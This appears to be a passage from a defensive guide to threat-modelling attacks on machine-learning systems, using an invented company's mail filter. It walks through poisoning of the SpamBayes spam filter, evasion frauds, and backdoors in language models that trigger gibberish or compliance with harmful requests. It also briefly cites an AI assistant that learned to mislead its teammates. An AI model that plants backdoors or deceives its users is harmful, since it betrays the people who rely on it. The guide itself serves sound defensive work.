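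### The ladder of Papernot and colleagues

Researchers studying evasion often grade adversary goals on a four-step scale from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015). The routing model illustrates each step here.

| Step | What the adversary needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | The model becomes less sure of its output | A complaint still goes to legal, but with a score of 55% instead of 95% |
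| Misclassification | The output changes to any other class | The complaint goes to sales or accounts |
| Targeted misclassification | Some input, which the adversary may invent, gets a chosen class | A message of random words goes to accounts |
| Source/target misclassification | A given input gets a chosen class | The complaint, slightly reworded, goes to accounts |

The last two steps are easiest to tell apart in images. Papernot and colleagues cite researchers who generated a picture of noise that a neural network confidently labelled as a television. This was targeted misclassification because the picture had no true class. Other researchers made tiny changes to a photograph of a vehicle until a network labelled it an ostrich, which was source/target misclassification.

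Later surveys use fewer levels of specificity. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) keeps confidence reduction but notes that research on adversarial examples had not explored it. Confidence reduction could still matter to the company, for example if the filter put messages it classified with low confidence in a queue that staff read once a week. An adversary pursuing goal B would then only have to lower the filter's confidence about the bid on the closing day.

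The ladder is a flawed scale of specificity because the first three steps set increasingly strict requirements for the output, while the fourth adds a requirement for the input. The ladder also has no step for the number of inputs, so goal A doesn't fit on it. Goal D doesn't fit either, because Papernot and colleagues consider only the integrity of a classifier's outputs. For the company's filter, the second and fourth steps are equivalent once the message is fixed, because the message could receive only one other class.

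### Four meanings of "targeted"

An author who calls an attack "targeted" may mean that the adversary has chosen which victim to harm, which inputs the model must get wrong, which wrong output it must give, or which record to learn about.

In research on poisoning, "targeted" mostly refers to chosen inputs. Muñoz-González and colleagues, Biggio and Roli, and Fazelnia, Khokhlov and Mirakhorli (2022) all use it this way, the last in *Attacks, Defenses, and Tools*, a framework for software designers. In research on evasion, it often refers to a chosen output, as in the third step of the ladder. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) notes that "targeted" refers to the range of an attack in its own field but to a specific error in computer vision. Muñoz-González and colleagues and Biggio and Roli knew of the output sense but rejected it in footnotes, saying it would cause confusion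 with earlier work.

A company's security team usually calls an attack targeted if the attacker picked that company. Barreno and colleagues would call some of these attacks indiscriminate. In their example, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge spam campaign, and the victim's inbox fills up with bounced messages and angry replies. They call the attack targeted if the spammer wants to flood one particular inbox, and indiscriminate if the spammer has a broader set to choose from, "such as when going after an organization".

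Some definitions combine victims and inputs. Biggio and Roli describe a targeted attack as one on a specific set of samples, meant to reach a given user or service. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, gives the example of one malware sample meant to infect one particular device. Both the victim and the input are specific in that example, but an attack can be specific in only one of these ways. Someone with a grudge against the company could pursue goal A against it alone, so the victim would be specific and the inputs general.

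*Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) uses "targeted" in two ways. Its overview repeats Barreno's distinction between a particular instance and a wider class. Its section on threat modelling then defines a targeted attack as one against a specific algorithm or architecture, and an indiscriminate attack as one against any machine-learning system. This second usage is closest to the question about the victim, but the victim is a type of model. It may suit a supplier whose product many companies use, but it can't separate goals A, B and C, which all involve the same filter.

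Definitions also differ on how small a set of inputs must be for an attack to count as targeted. An open textbook from eCampusOntario says that a targeted attack focuses on one particular case, but its example is an attacker who gets a model to classify legitimate mail as spam, and legitimate mail is a whole class. On that reading, goal A would be targeted even though it covers 99,000 messages a day. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) defines targeted attacks as focused on a particular "class/sample", which leaves the size of the set open. The definition also leaves unclear whether the class is the one the inputs belong to or the one the adversary wants them to receive.

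The question about records comes up in privacy attacks. Fazelnia and colleagues include membership inference in their framework, but they define specificity by which samples the attack affects and which wrong class they receive. Neither definition fits goal D. The adversary may well submit the employee's message to the filter, but only to learn about the training data, and the filter need not give a wrong output. The adversary succeeds by correctly determining whether the message was in the training data. Such goals can also be more or less specific, because an adversary who would settle for identifying any training message has a less specific goal than one who wants to know about a single employee's message.

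Answering the questions separately for the company's mail system gives this:

| Goal | Which victim? | Which inputs? | Which wrong output? | Which record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: staff stop using the filter | The company | Any legitimate messages, if there are enough of them | "Blocked" | None |
| B: the filter blocks a bid | The supplier, and the company if it ends up with a worse offer | The bid | "Blocked" | None |
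| C: a fraudulent message reaches the finance director | The company | One fixed message, or any version that would deceive the director | "Delivered" | None |
| D: the adversary learns whether a message was in the training data | The employee | None in particular | None | The employee's message |

Goal C is still ambiguous in the table. As first stated, it does not specify whether the fraudster has one message or is willing to try fifty, which affects how likely the fraud is to succeed.

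### Are more specific goals harder to achieve?

Many authors assume that more specific goals are harder to achieve. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), difficulty rises from confidence reduction to targeted misclassification. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) reports that most work on attacks against trained models treats targeted attacks as a constrained form of indiscriminate ones.

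If every outcome that satisfies goal G also satisfies goal H, then any attack that achieves G also achieves H. H therefore cannot be harder than G for an adversary with the same capabilities and knowledge. For example, sending a complaint to sales is one way of sending it to the wrong team, so the error-generic goal (any wrong team) is no harder than the error-specific one (sales).

The two versions of goal C are related in the same way, and the gap between them can be large. The filter misses 5% of malicious messages, so if a fraudster's messages did no better than average, a single fixed message would have a 5% chance of getting through. With 20 versions, the fraudster would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰) if the filter's mistakes on them were independent. Versions of one message resemble each other, so the mistakes would not be independent and the real figure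 would probably be lower, though it could not fall below the chance of the version most likely to pass.

Neither goal A nor goal B includes the other. Blocking the bid does almost nothing towards blocking 10% of legitimate mail, and an adversary who blocked 10% might still let the bid through. We therefore can't deduce which goal is harder from logic alone. There is some reason to expect goal B to be easier, since changing one decision means shifting the model's boundary between classes past only one point, rather than past the many points needed to degrade the whole model.

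Results on neural networks are consistent with this. *MetaPoison* (2020) presents a method for poisoning image classifiers and tests it on goals ranging from a single image to all images. The broader attacks raised the error rate by only a few percentage points, while the more targeted ones reached double-digit success rates. The paper's explanation is that a broad attack has to satisfy constraints from many images at once. The first figure is added error across a test set and the second is success on chosen images, so they support the general direction more than any exact ratio. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) likewise found that existing general attacks often fail against deep networks when the adversary has access only to the training data.

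Simpler models can behave differently. The adversary who made a spam filter useless with 1% of the training messages needed only lists of words. In experiments by Barreno and colleagues, an adversary with the same share who wanted to block one particular email never got the filter to label it as spam when they guessed only 10% of its words. However, a defence that checked each new training message was more effective against the general attack, throwing out all of its messages but at most a quarter of those from the specific attack.

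Attacks with specific goals can also be easier to disrupt. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that a small movement of the decision boundary is more likely to undo an attack that depends on one point than one that depends on many. They suggested that defenders could therefore place the boundary partly at random, though they described their ideas about defences as speculative.

A reviewer who reads in a threat model that an attack is "targeted and therefore unlikely" should ask which less specific goal the author is comparing it with. If achieving the targeted goal always achieves the less specific one too, the comparison is sound as far as difficulty goes. Otherwise the author needs evidence about that kind of model, the adversary's knowledge and the defences in use.

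### A template for writing the goal

The simplest way to prevent confusion is to keep "targeted" out of the description of the goal. If a register needs a label for comparison with published work, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, offers "sample-specific" and "sample-generic" for the choice of inputs, alongside the usual "error-specific" and "error-generic". The description itself can follow this template:

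> Within [period], the adversary wants [system] to give [any wrong output / this output] for [this input / at least one of these inputs / at least this share of these inputs], so that [effect on a named victim].

For a goal about information, the middle part becomes "to reveal [this fact] about [this record / at least one of these records]". The invented company's goals then read as follows, with the periods and the 10% threshold as assumptions that its staff would have to check:

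- Goal A: Within a month, the adversary wants the company's filter to give the output "blocked" for at least 10% of legitimate messages, whichever they are, so that the company's staff stop using it.
- Goal B: On the closing day, the adversary wants the company's filter to give the output "blocked" for the named supplier's bid, so that the supplier loses the contract.
- Goal C: Within the quarter, the adversary wants the company's filter to give the output "delivered" for at least one version of a false invoice sent to the finance director, so that the company pays it.
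- Goal D: Within a year, the adversary wants the company's filter to reveal whether one named employee's message was in its training data, so that the employee loses the secrecy of having received and reported it.

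## Assessing general goals: degraded performance and lost trust

An adversary can pursue a general goal in at least three ways: poisoning that makes a model worse on everything, inputs that use up computing time or money, and floods of false alarms or junk that use up people's attention. Each affects a different measurement. To judge whether goal A (staff stop using the filter) is realistic, a company also has to consider how its staff would react, because they could put up with a bad filter for months or abandon a good one after a few embarrassing mistakes.

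### Indiscriminate poisoning

To make a model worse on everything, an adversary needs influence over some of the training data and a way to choose examples that do broad damage. In the classic demonstration, from 2008, Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads.

SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers that contain the word w. The raw score is

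P(w) = N_H N_S(w) / (N_H N_S(w) + N_S N_H(w))

A score near 1 means the word is typical of spam. The filter smooths these scores and combines the most extreme ones into a score for the whole message. By default, it labels a message legitimate if the score is 0.15 or less, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

In the dictionary attack, the adversary sends spam containing as many different words as possible. When the victim trains on it, the scores of all those words rise. Suppose a training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a word appears in 20 of the legitimate messages and 2 of the spam messages. Its raw score is 0.09. Training on 101 attack messages that contain the word raises its score to 0.83. The score of a word that appears in a thousand legitimate messages rises much less, so most of the damage should come from rarer words.

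Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. When attack messages using this list made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. At the invented company, that would be 35,640 messages a day.

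The focused attack uses the same method against one expected message. The filter misclassified the target 32% of the time when the attacker guessed half of the target's words correctly and used 100 attack messages against a training set of 5,000. In the experiment described earlier, the attacker guessed 30% of the words and used 300 attack messages. The paper gives this as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.

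The simplest dictionary attack in the SpamBayes work doesn't require full knowledge of the system, although Vassilev and colleagues describe the work as white-box. The adversary only has to know which language the victim's mail is in. A reviewer who takes "white-box" to mean that outsiders can't carry out the attack would underestimate the threat.

The invented company may be more exposed than these percentages suggest. If its staff reported every mistake the filter made, they would report 149 messages a day, or 1,043 a week. About 11 attack messages would then make up 1% of a week's training data. The adversary would still have to get them past the current filter to someone who reports them as malicious. A message stuffed with thousands of unrelated words would have trouble getting past the filter, but anyone who received it would probably report it.

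Later research on larger models is mixed. The experiments on neural networks described earlier suggest that general attacks on them are hard. Vassilev and colleagues list successful availability attacks on neural networks, including some in which the adversary cannot choose the labels, but note that those based on optimisation may require white-box access. Mislabelling training examples requires less knowledge but may require a large share of the data. These findings don't establish how easily an adversary could degrade a large language model such as the one behind the company's assistant, so a reviewer shouldn't apply the 1% figure to it.

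The operator would see a drop in standard measures such as accuracy, precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the system flags). Calculating any of these requires correct labels. The operator learns that it has blocked a legitimate message only if somebody finds the message and reports the mistake, so its reported false-positive rate could stay the same while the true rate rises.

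### Inputs that exhaust time or money

An energy-latency attack requires only the ability to send inputs to the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have developed such attacks for neural networks on many vision and language tasks. The model's answers can all be correct during an attack, so measuring accuracy can fail to detect it.

Message counts may not reveal much either. Suppose the company's filter handles messages one at a time and normally takes 0.05 seconds for each, so a day's 100,000 messages need about 83 minutes of computing. If an adversary could make 1,000 of them take a minute each, the total would rise to about 18 hours, but the median time would still be 0.05 seconds. To notice the slowdown, the operator would have to look at total computing time, the slowest messages or the bill.

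The harm then depends on what the system does when it falls behind. If the company holds mail until the filter has checked it, everyone's mail arrives late. If it delivers unchecked mail after a time limit, the attack lets malicious messages through, and an adversary who wants that result has an integrity goal. An entry for this kind of attack should therefore state which setting the company uses.

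### Floods of false alarms and junk data

Some attacks exhaust human attention. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) compares them to ordinary denial of service. The adversary generates feints that occupy human operators, who then miss important information. *DDoD* (2023) describes attacks on teams of people and AI systems that deplete both computing resources and human attention.

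The adversary has to know what triggers an alert and be able to trigger it easily, but doesn't have to change or fool the model. Suppose someone sends the company 10,000 crude malicious messages in a day and the filter correctly blocks all of them. The filter's accuracy rises slightly, from 99.85% to 99.86%, but anyone looking for a missing bid now has to search through 11,049 blocked messages instead of 1,049. The useful measurements are the number of items waiting for review, the age of the oldest, and the number of items people close without looking at them.

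An adversary can also flood reviewers with real false positives by poisoning the filter or finding legitimate-looking inputs that it flags. These false positives lower accuracy, but by less than their effect on reviewers might suggest.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose an attack raises the company's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 5% and the filter still blocks 950 of the 1,000 malicious messages.

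| False-positive rate | Legitimate messages blocked per day | All messages blocked per day | Share of blocked mail that is legitimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (normal) | 99 | 1,049 | 9% | 99.85% |
| 1% | 990 | 1,940 | 51% | 98.96% |
| 5% | 4,950 | 5,900 | 84% | 95.00% |
| 10% (threshold assumed for goal A) | 9,900 | 10,850 | 91% | 90.05% |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the filter still classifies 95% of all messages correctly, but five out of every six messages it blocks are legitimate. The company receives 99 legitimate messages for every malicious one, so even a small error rate on legitimate mail produces more blocked messages than there are real threats. Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in the performance of systems that detect intrusions into computer networks, for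 the same reason.

"False-alarm rate" can refer to either the first or the fourth column of the table. A supplier who promises a rate of 5% probably means the share of harmless items that its product flags. In studies of security analysts, the term often means the share of alarms that are false, which is 84% in this example. Confusing the two would make the attack look about seventeen times milder.

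### From errors to lost trust

An attack on trust causes the system to make errors that people notice, and they then change their behaviour by ignoring its alerts, working around it or redoing its work by hand. Trust itself is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate how much they trust the system.

#### Do people notice the errors?

A mail filter's false positives are easy to miss. The recipient doesn't know the message existed, and Nelson and colleagues observe that typical users rarely if ever look in the spam folder. Often the first person to notice is the sender, who gets no reply. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, give email sorting as an example of a low-risk task in which people accept a model's suggestions with little scrutiny, so an adversary can cause more errors before anyone detects them. This delay helps an adversary who wants to stay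 hidden but hinders one who wants staff to lose patience with the filter.

Users may keep trusting an AI system even when its problems are visible. In a test of *CRiDiT* (2026), a system for tracking users' trust in AI while they work with it, participants did not revise their trust on 16 of the 25 occasions when the system's performance degraded. The test was small and was not designed to isolate causes. *When AI Persuades* (2026) tested more deliberate concealment by giving more than 200 people misleading explanations for an AI system's incorrect outputs. The explanations did not substantially reduce participants' trust scores. An adversary who can control a system's explanations may therefore be able to lower its accuracy without lowering trust.

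#### Do noticed errors reduce trust?

Lu, Li and colleagues ran the most direct experiment, reported in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023). They asked people to identify birds in photographs with the help of a model that was 96% accurate on test images. Each participant gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. In five of the first 16 tasks, the researchers altered the image so that the model got it wrong. They then measured trust and reliance over ten further tasks, all of which the model got right.

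The 225 participants retained for analysis all faced the same number of attacks. One group saw them on random tasks, and the other saw them on birds that people generally found easy, where the model's mistakes should have been obvious. The second group agreed with the model less often afterwards (p = 0.031) and reported marginally lower trust (p = 0.07). The absurdity of the model's wrong answers made no significant difference.

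These effects are modest. The timing of the attacks explained about 2% of the variation in how often people agreed with the model. Timing had no significant effect on how often they switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it, which is arguably a better measure of reliance. The experiment also had no group without attacks, so it shows that some errors damage trust more than others but not how much the attacks reduced trust overall.

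#### Does lower trust change behaviour?

In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who trusted an AI assistant less were more likely to under-rely on it, rejecting help they should have accepted. The correlations between trust and under-reliance were very strong, ranging from −0.74 to −0.90 across tasks. But the researchers calculated them from averages at each level of trust, which hide differences between individuals, so trust would predict one person's behaviour less well. The correlations also don't show that lower trust caused the under-reliance.

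*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) is the most relevant study of false alarms. The researchers recruited volunteers through computing mailing lists, a university's IT security office and security courses, and asked them to act as junior analysts. Each volunteer saw 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities and decided which to pass to a senior colleague. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other, close to the 84% in the mail example. The researchers did not tell participants how reliable the system was or whether their decisions were correct.

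| Median result | 50% false alarms (25 people) | 86% false alarms (26 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real attacks passed on | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Minutes to finish | 13.4 | 18.8 |

The second group found about the same share of real attacks as the first but took 40% longer. They did not start ignoring alarms. One participant said they had passed many doubtful cases on "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

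Most of the fall in precision, from 0.80 to 0.33, follows from the mix of alarms. The first group's medians imply that they escalated roughly one in five false alarms. If the second group had behaved the same way, their precision would still have fallen to about 0.4, because they saw 43 false alarms and only 7 real ones. Average overall correctness was almost identical, at 0.75 and 0.76. The extra time is therefore better evidence that false alarms changed people's behaviour.

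The times also give a rough estimate of how much work a flood of false alarms would create. Participants averaged 15.6 seconds per alarm in the first group and 21.4 in the second. At those speeds, reviewing all of the company's blocked mail would take about 4.5 hours on a normal day and 35 hours on a day with a 5% false-positive rate. The company would have to hire more reviewers or stop reviewing everything.

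Older experiments summarised in the same paper did find that people ignore unreliable alarms. Operators told that an alarm was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to it at roughly those rates. When they had no way to check an alarm, they tended to respond to all of them or ignore all of them. The junior analysts had a guide that helped them check each alarm, which may be why they slowed down instead of giving up. Staff who can judge a blocked message for themselves are in a similar position to those analysts.

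There is good evidence that unreliable alarms waste people's time, and fair evidence that they make people comply less. The evidence that these effects lead an organisation to abandon a system is weaker, because none of these experiments followed an organisation that far. Participants also worked for about an hour at most, while the annoyance of staff at a real company could build over months.

### Is lost trust a goal or a consequence?

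*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) lists slowing an AI system down, flooding it with false positives and degrading its accuracy as possible attacker goals, and mentions eroded trust as a result. Lu and colleagues treat reduced trust as the objective itself. They model an attacker who gains when people trust the system less. Each attack also has a downside for the attacker, such as the risk of exposure, so the attacker waits for the most damaging moment. ATLAS includes loss of confidence among the effects of degrading a model.

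The right description depends on the adversary, and two hypothetical outcomes help to separate the cases. In the first, the filter gets much worse but staff keep using it. In the second, it works as well as ever but staff turn it off. The spammer in Nelson and colleagues' example would prefer the second outcome, because lost trust is a means to delivering mail. A competitor of the filter's supplier might want the loss of trust for its own sake. Someone who only wants to disrupt the company's correspondence would be happy with the first outcome, and any loss of trust would be a side effect.

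Lost trust can even work against the adversary. Fan and colleagues argue that attacks on AI-assisted decisions are self-limiting, because people who have seen enough errors stop relying on the model, after which its wrong answers have no effect. Their evidence for how attacks play out over time comes from simulations. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an adversarial AI assistant on a trivia team learned to estimate how much its human teammates trusted it, and used those estimates to steer them into worse decisions. An adversary like this needs trust to last, whereas one pursuing Goal A succeeds when people stop relying on the system.

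An attack could in principle destroy trust while barely changing accuracy. If the company's filter blocked ten extra messages in one day, all from its largest customer to the chief executive, false positives would rise from 99 to 109 and accuracy would fall from 99.85% to 99.84%. The chief executive might still order the IT department to turn the filter off. Lu and colleagues' result supports part of this idea, because the same number of errors did more damage when people could easily recognise them. But their attacks affected nearly a third of the first 16 tasks, so the result doesn't show that a few errors among 100,000 messages would be enough to destroy trust.

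The adversary's goal in this example would still be general if any ten embarrassing errors would achieve it. But the example does mean that the 10% threshold in the written version of goal A may be far too high or far too low. The company can replace it with a behavioural threshold, such as "so that at least a quarter of staff ask for an exemption from the filter", and treat raising the false-positive rate as only one way to reach it.

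### Controls that fit general goals

General attacks have widespread effects, so inexpensive monitoring can detect many of them. The company could read a random sample of 50 blocked messages each day. Normally about 5 would be legitimate, but if an attack raised the false-positive rate to 5%, about 42 would be. This check doesn't depend on staff reports, which may stop just as people lose trust in the filter.

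Assessments should compare performance with a fixed baseline. If an adversary increased the false-positive rate by a tenth of its current value each week, the rate would go from 0.1% to 5% in about 41 weeks, but a report that compared each week only with the previous one would never show a large jump.

Monitoring detects poisoning only after the model has learned from it, so Vassilev and colleagues also describe ways to prevent it at the training stage. One is to remove suspicious examples before the model learns from them. Another is to make training less sensitive to such examples, for instance by training several models and combining their predictions by vote.

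Nelson and colleagues tested a method of the first kind called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI (Vassilev and colleagues expand it as "Region of Non-Interest"). For each new message, the defender trains one small filter on 20 other messages and another on those 20 plus the new message, then compares their errors on 50 more. The defender repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the message if it does significant harm on average. Every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a threshold separated them perfectly. The test was preliminary and used 120 ordinary spam messages. An adversary who knew about the threshold could try shorter messages that each do less damage.

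Their other defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to suit the poisoned scores. Under attack, the filter no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam as "unsure", even when the adversary controlled only 1% of the training data. Users would have had to sort that mail themselves, so the adversary would still have come close to succeeding. A test of any defence against goal A should therefore measure how much work the filter still saves, as well as its false positives.

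Controls for the other routes are mostly limits on what one sender can consume:

| Route | Control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Screen new training messages, limit how many from one source enter training, and keep the previous model so that staff can restore it | The adversary spreads the attack over many senders and weeks |
| Exhausting inputs | Cap the computing time per message and the spending per day | The adversary uses up the daily budget, and the cap itself stops the service |
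| Floods of alarms or junk | Group similar items so that one decision covers all of them, and review mail from known customers and suppliers first | The adversary varies the messages or imitates a known supplier |

None of these controls reduces the damage from a few conspicuous errors. To limit that damage, the company needs to let staff quickly release a wrongly blocked message and learn why the filter blocked it. It should also decide in advance who may turn the filter off and what will replace it, so that a decision made in anger does not leave 1,000 malicious messages a day unfiltered.

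## Assessing specific goals: one chosen error or one chosen record

An adversary with a specific goal can succeed while barely changing any average that would reveal a general attack. For example, blocking the supplier's bid (goal B) raises the day's false-positive rate only from 0.100% to 0.101%. The number of false positives varies even without an attack. If the filter had an independent 0.1% chance of blocking each legitimate message, the daily total would typically differ from 99 by about 10, so nobody would notice one extra error. Collecting more data makes the error even harder to notice, because over a month the bid is one of nearly three million legitimate messages.

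Sampling doesn't help much either. A daily check of 50 blocked messages would include the bid only about 5% of the time.

Researchers from Mithril Security demonstrated the problem on the language model GPT-J-6B. According to MITRE, they edited the model so that it would name Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They then compared it with the original on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found a difference in accuracy of only 0.1%. A benchmark about toxic language would not be expected to include questions about moon landings. A broad test of general knowledge might include one such question among thousands, and a wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake. To assess a specific goal, testers have to measure what happens to the chosen input or record.

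### When the adversary writes the input

In goal C, the fraudster writes the message and can keep changing it until the filter lets it through, so evasion is the obvious method. Fraudsters have used a similar approach against face recognition in at least two large frauds.

MITRE (2023) mentions "losses of over $77 million" in a fact sheet, from an attack on a face-recognition system at a foreign tax authority. According to the matching ATLAS case study, the target was the Shanghai government's tax office, and two people began the scheme in 2018. They bought identity details and high-definition photographs on an online black market and turned the photographs into videos of moving faces, which the verification service accepted as live camera footage. They then used the tax system to send invoices from a shell company.

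According to the case study, the pair fraudulently collected $77 million, but prosecutors valued the fake invoices at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. The face value of an invoice is different from the fraudster's income and from the tax that a government loses. Anyone using the case to estimate harm should treat the figure as the size of the fraud, not as the tax authority's loss.

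The fraudsters needed one particular output, a successful verification, for inputs they controlled. They probably didn't mind whose identity they used as long as the photographs were good enough, so their goal was specific about the output but not the person.

The videos showed the real faces of the people whose identities the pair had bought, so the system may well have matched each face to the right name. The check for a live person in front of the camera failed. Measuring how accurately the system matched ordinary users' faces would not have revealed this weakness.

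Similarly, a man in California filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021. He wore the same wig in the photograph on a forged driving licence and in the selfie he sent to ID.me, a company that verifies identities, so both pictures did show the same person. MITRE reports that dozens of the claims succeeded and that he received at least $3.4 million. He did not need any particular claim to succeed, so he could still profit if most of them failed.

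Whether the adversary achieves Goal C also depends on more than the model's accuracy. A false invoice may be identical to a genuine one except for the bank account number, so a filter that judges wording is unlikely to stop it. The finance department can stop this fraud by phoning the supplier on a known number before paying into a new account.

The company can test the filter itself against goal C by asking testers to write versions of a false invoice and counting how many get through. A short test gives weak reassurance. If the filter blocked all 50 versions, the true chance of a version getting through could still be nearly 6% (at 95% confidence), which would give a fraudster with 20 independent attempts about a 70% chance of at least one success. If it blocked all 300 versions in a longer test, the fraudster's chance could still be about 18%. These figures assume that real fraudsters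 are no better at writing these messages than the testers.

It also helps to limit what a fraudster can learn from each attempt. MITRE reports that Proofpoint's email security product left its model's safety scores in email headers. The researchers who got past the product used the scores from their test messages to train their substitute model. Without the scores, they could have learned only whether each message arrived.

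### When the adversary has to change the model

A rival bidder doesn't write the supplier's email, so evasion is of little use for goal B. The rival has to change how the filter treats a message someone else will send, usually through targeted poisoning, as in the SpamBayes attack that used guesses at the words in an expected email.

The poisoning has to happen before the bid arrives, which gives the company a chance to find it. The company can keep a set of reference messages, such as last year's bids from every invited supplier, and run them through each retrained filter before deploying it. Testers should compare scores as well as decisions. Suppose the filter blocks messages that score above 0.9, and one supplier's old bid goes from 0.10 to 0.60 in a week. The filter would still deliver that bid, but the jump is a good reason to look at the week's user reports. Staff could then retrain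 the filter without the reports that mention the supplier's products and see whether the score falls.

Reference messages could also improve the screening of training data. The screening method described earlier judges each new training message by its effect on a random selection of other mail. This probably explains why it caught at most a quarter of the messages in a specific attack, since a message designed to harm one future email may do little harm to the rest. Measuring each message's effect on the reference bids would better reflect the harm the adversary intends.

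This year's bid will contain words that last year's did not, and a rival may know some of them, so the company also needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the filter. On the closing day, someone can check every blocked message from an invited supplier. The company can also promise to acknowledge each bid within an hour, so that a supplier who hears nothing knows to call. These measures take a few minutes and work whether poisoning or an everyday mistake blocked the bid. Letting all mail from invited suppliers bypass the filter would also protect the bid, but it would make goal C easier, because a criminal who took over a supplier's mailbox could then reach the finance director unfiltered.

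### Backdoors

In targeted poisoning, the adversary has to predict which message will matter. A backdoor removes this difficulty because the adversary plants the behaviour first and can decide later which inputs will contain the trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether planting a backdoor in a larger language model takes more poisoned samples. The study, by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, was the largest published experiment on planting backdoors in early training when it appeared. Earlier work had assumed that an adversary controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so under that assumption the adversary must supply more poisoned text as models grow, which makes the attack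 less practical.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and repeated each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

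The measure of success was how much the perplexity of a model's output increased when the trigger was present. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of more than 50 indicated noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 at every model size, but the attack did not work with 100.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A poisoning rate of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length. The adversary needed roughly the same number of documents for a model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

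Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in smaller experiments with other planted behaviours. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In one fine-tuning experiment (further training of an existing model), this held even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In NIST's terms, the three behaviours serve three different goals:

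| Behaviour after the trigger | Models | Adversary's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Produces gibberish | Four sizes, trained from scratch | Availability breakdown |
| Switches from English to German | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters, from a point halfway through training | Integrity violation |
| Complies with harmful requests that it should refuse | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, during fine-tuning | Misuse enablement |

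The gibberish backdoor is awkward to classify because its trigger is specific while its effect is a loss of availability. A user who enters the trigger gets nothing useful from the model, which works normally for everyone else. How general the harm is depends on how often the trigger occurs in real use. A random string known only to the adversary might never affect the company, but if the trigger were the company's own name, the assistant could become useless for much of the company's daily work. An entry in a threat model should therefore include who is likely to enter the trigger and how often.

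The study doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from early training would survive the later training that turns a model into a finished product. When they continued to train on clean data, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. The behaviours were also simple, and the largest model was small by current standards. The company also shouldn't apply the figure to its mail filter, which is a different kind of model. The study does give a good reason to record an adversary's capability as a number of examples as well as a percentage, because a tiny percentage can be misleadingly reassuring.

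Backdoors are difficult to find by testing. In the fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned models behaved normally on ordinary inputs and on inputs containing phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who guesses a nearly correct phrase may see nothing unusual. Much of the protection therefore has to come from controlling what enters the training data and who can alter the stored model. Souly and colleagues also suggest searching the trained model for hidden behaviour, but as a direction for further research.

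### One record in the training data

Goal D is membership inference, because an adversary who sent an employee a message and kept a copy already knows its content. An adversary who doesn't have the record may instead try training-data extraction, a form of data reconstruction that involves getting the model to output the text.

#### Why average accuracy is a poor measure

Researchers often describe membership inference as a game. One player trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to show the adversary a record from the training data or a new one. The adversary guesses which it is. Random guessing is 50% accurate, so for years many researchers judged an attack by how far its accuracy exceeded 50%.

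Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that accuracy is the wrong measure of an attack's success. Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, although an adversary may care much more about wrongly identifying a record as a member than about missing one. It also averages over everyone, so a severe loss of privacy for a few people can go unnoticed.

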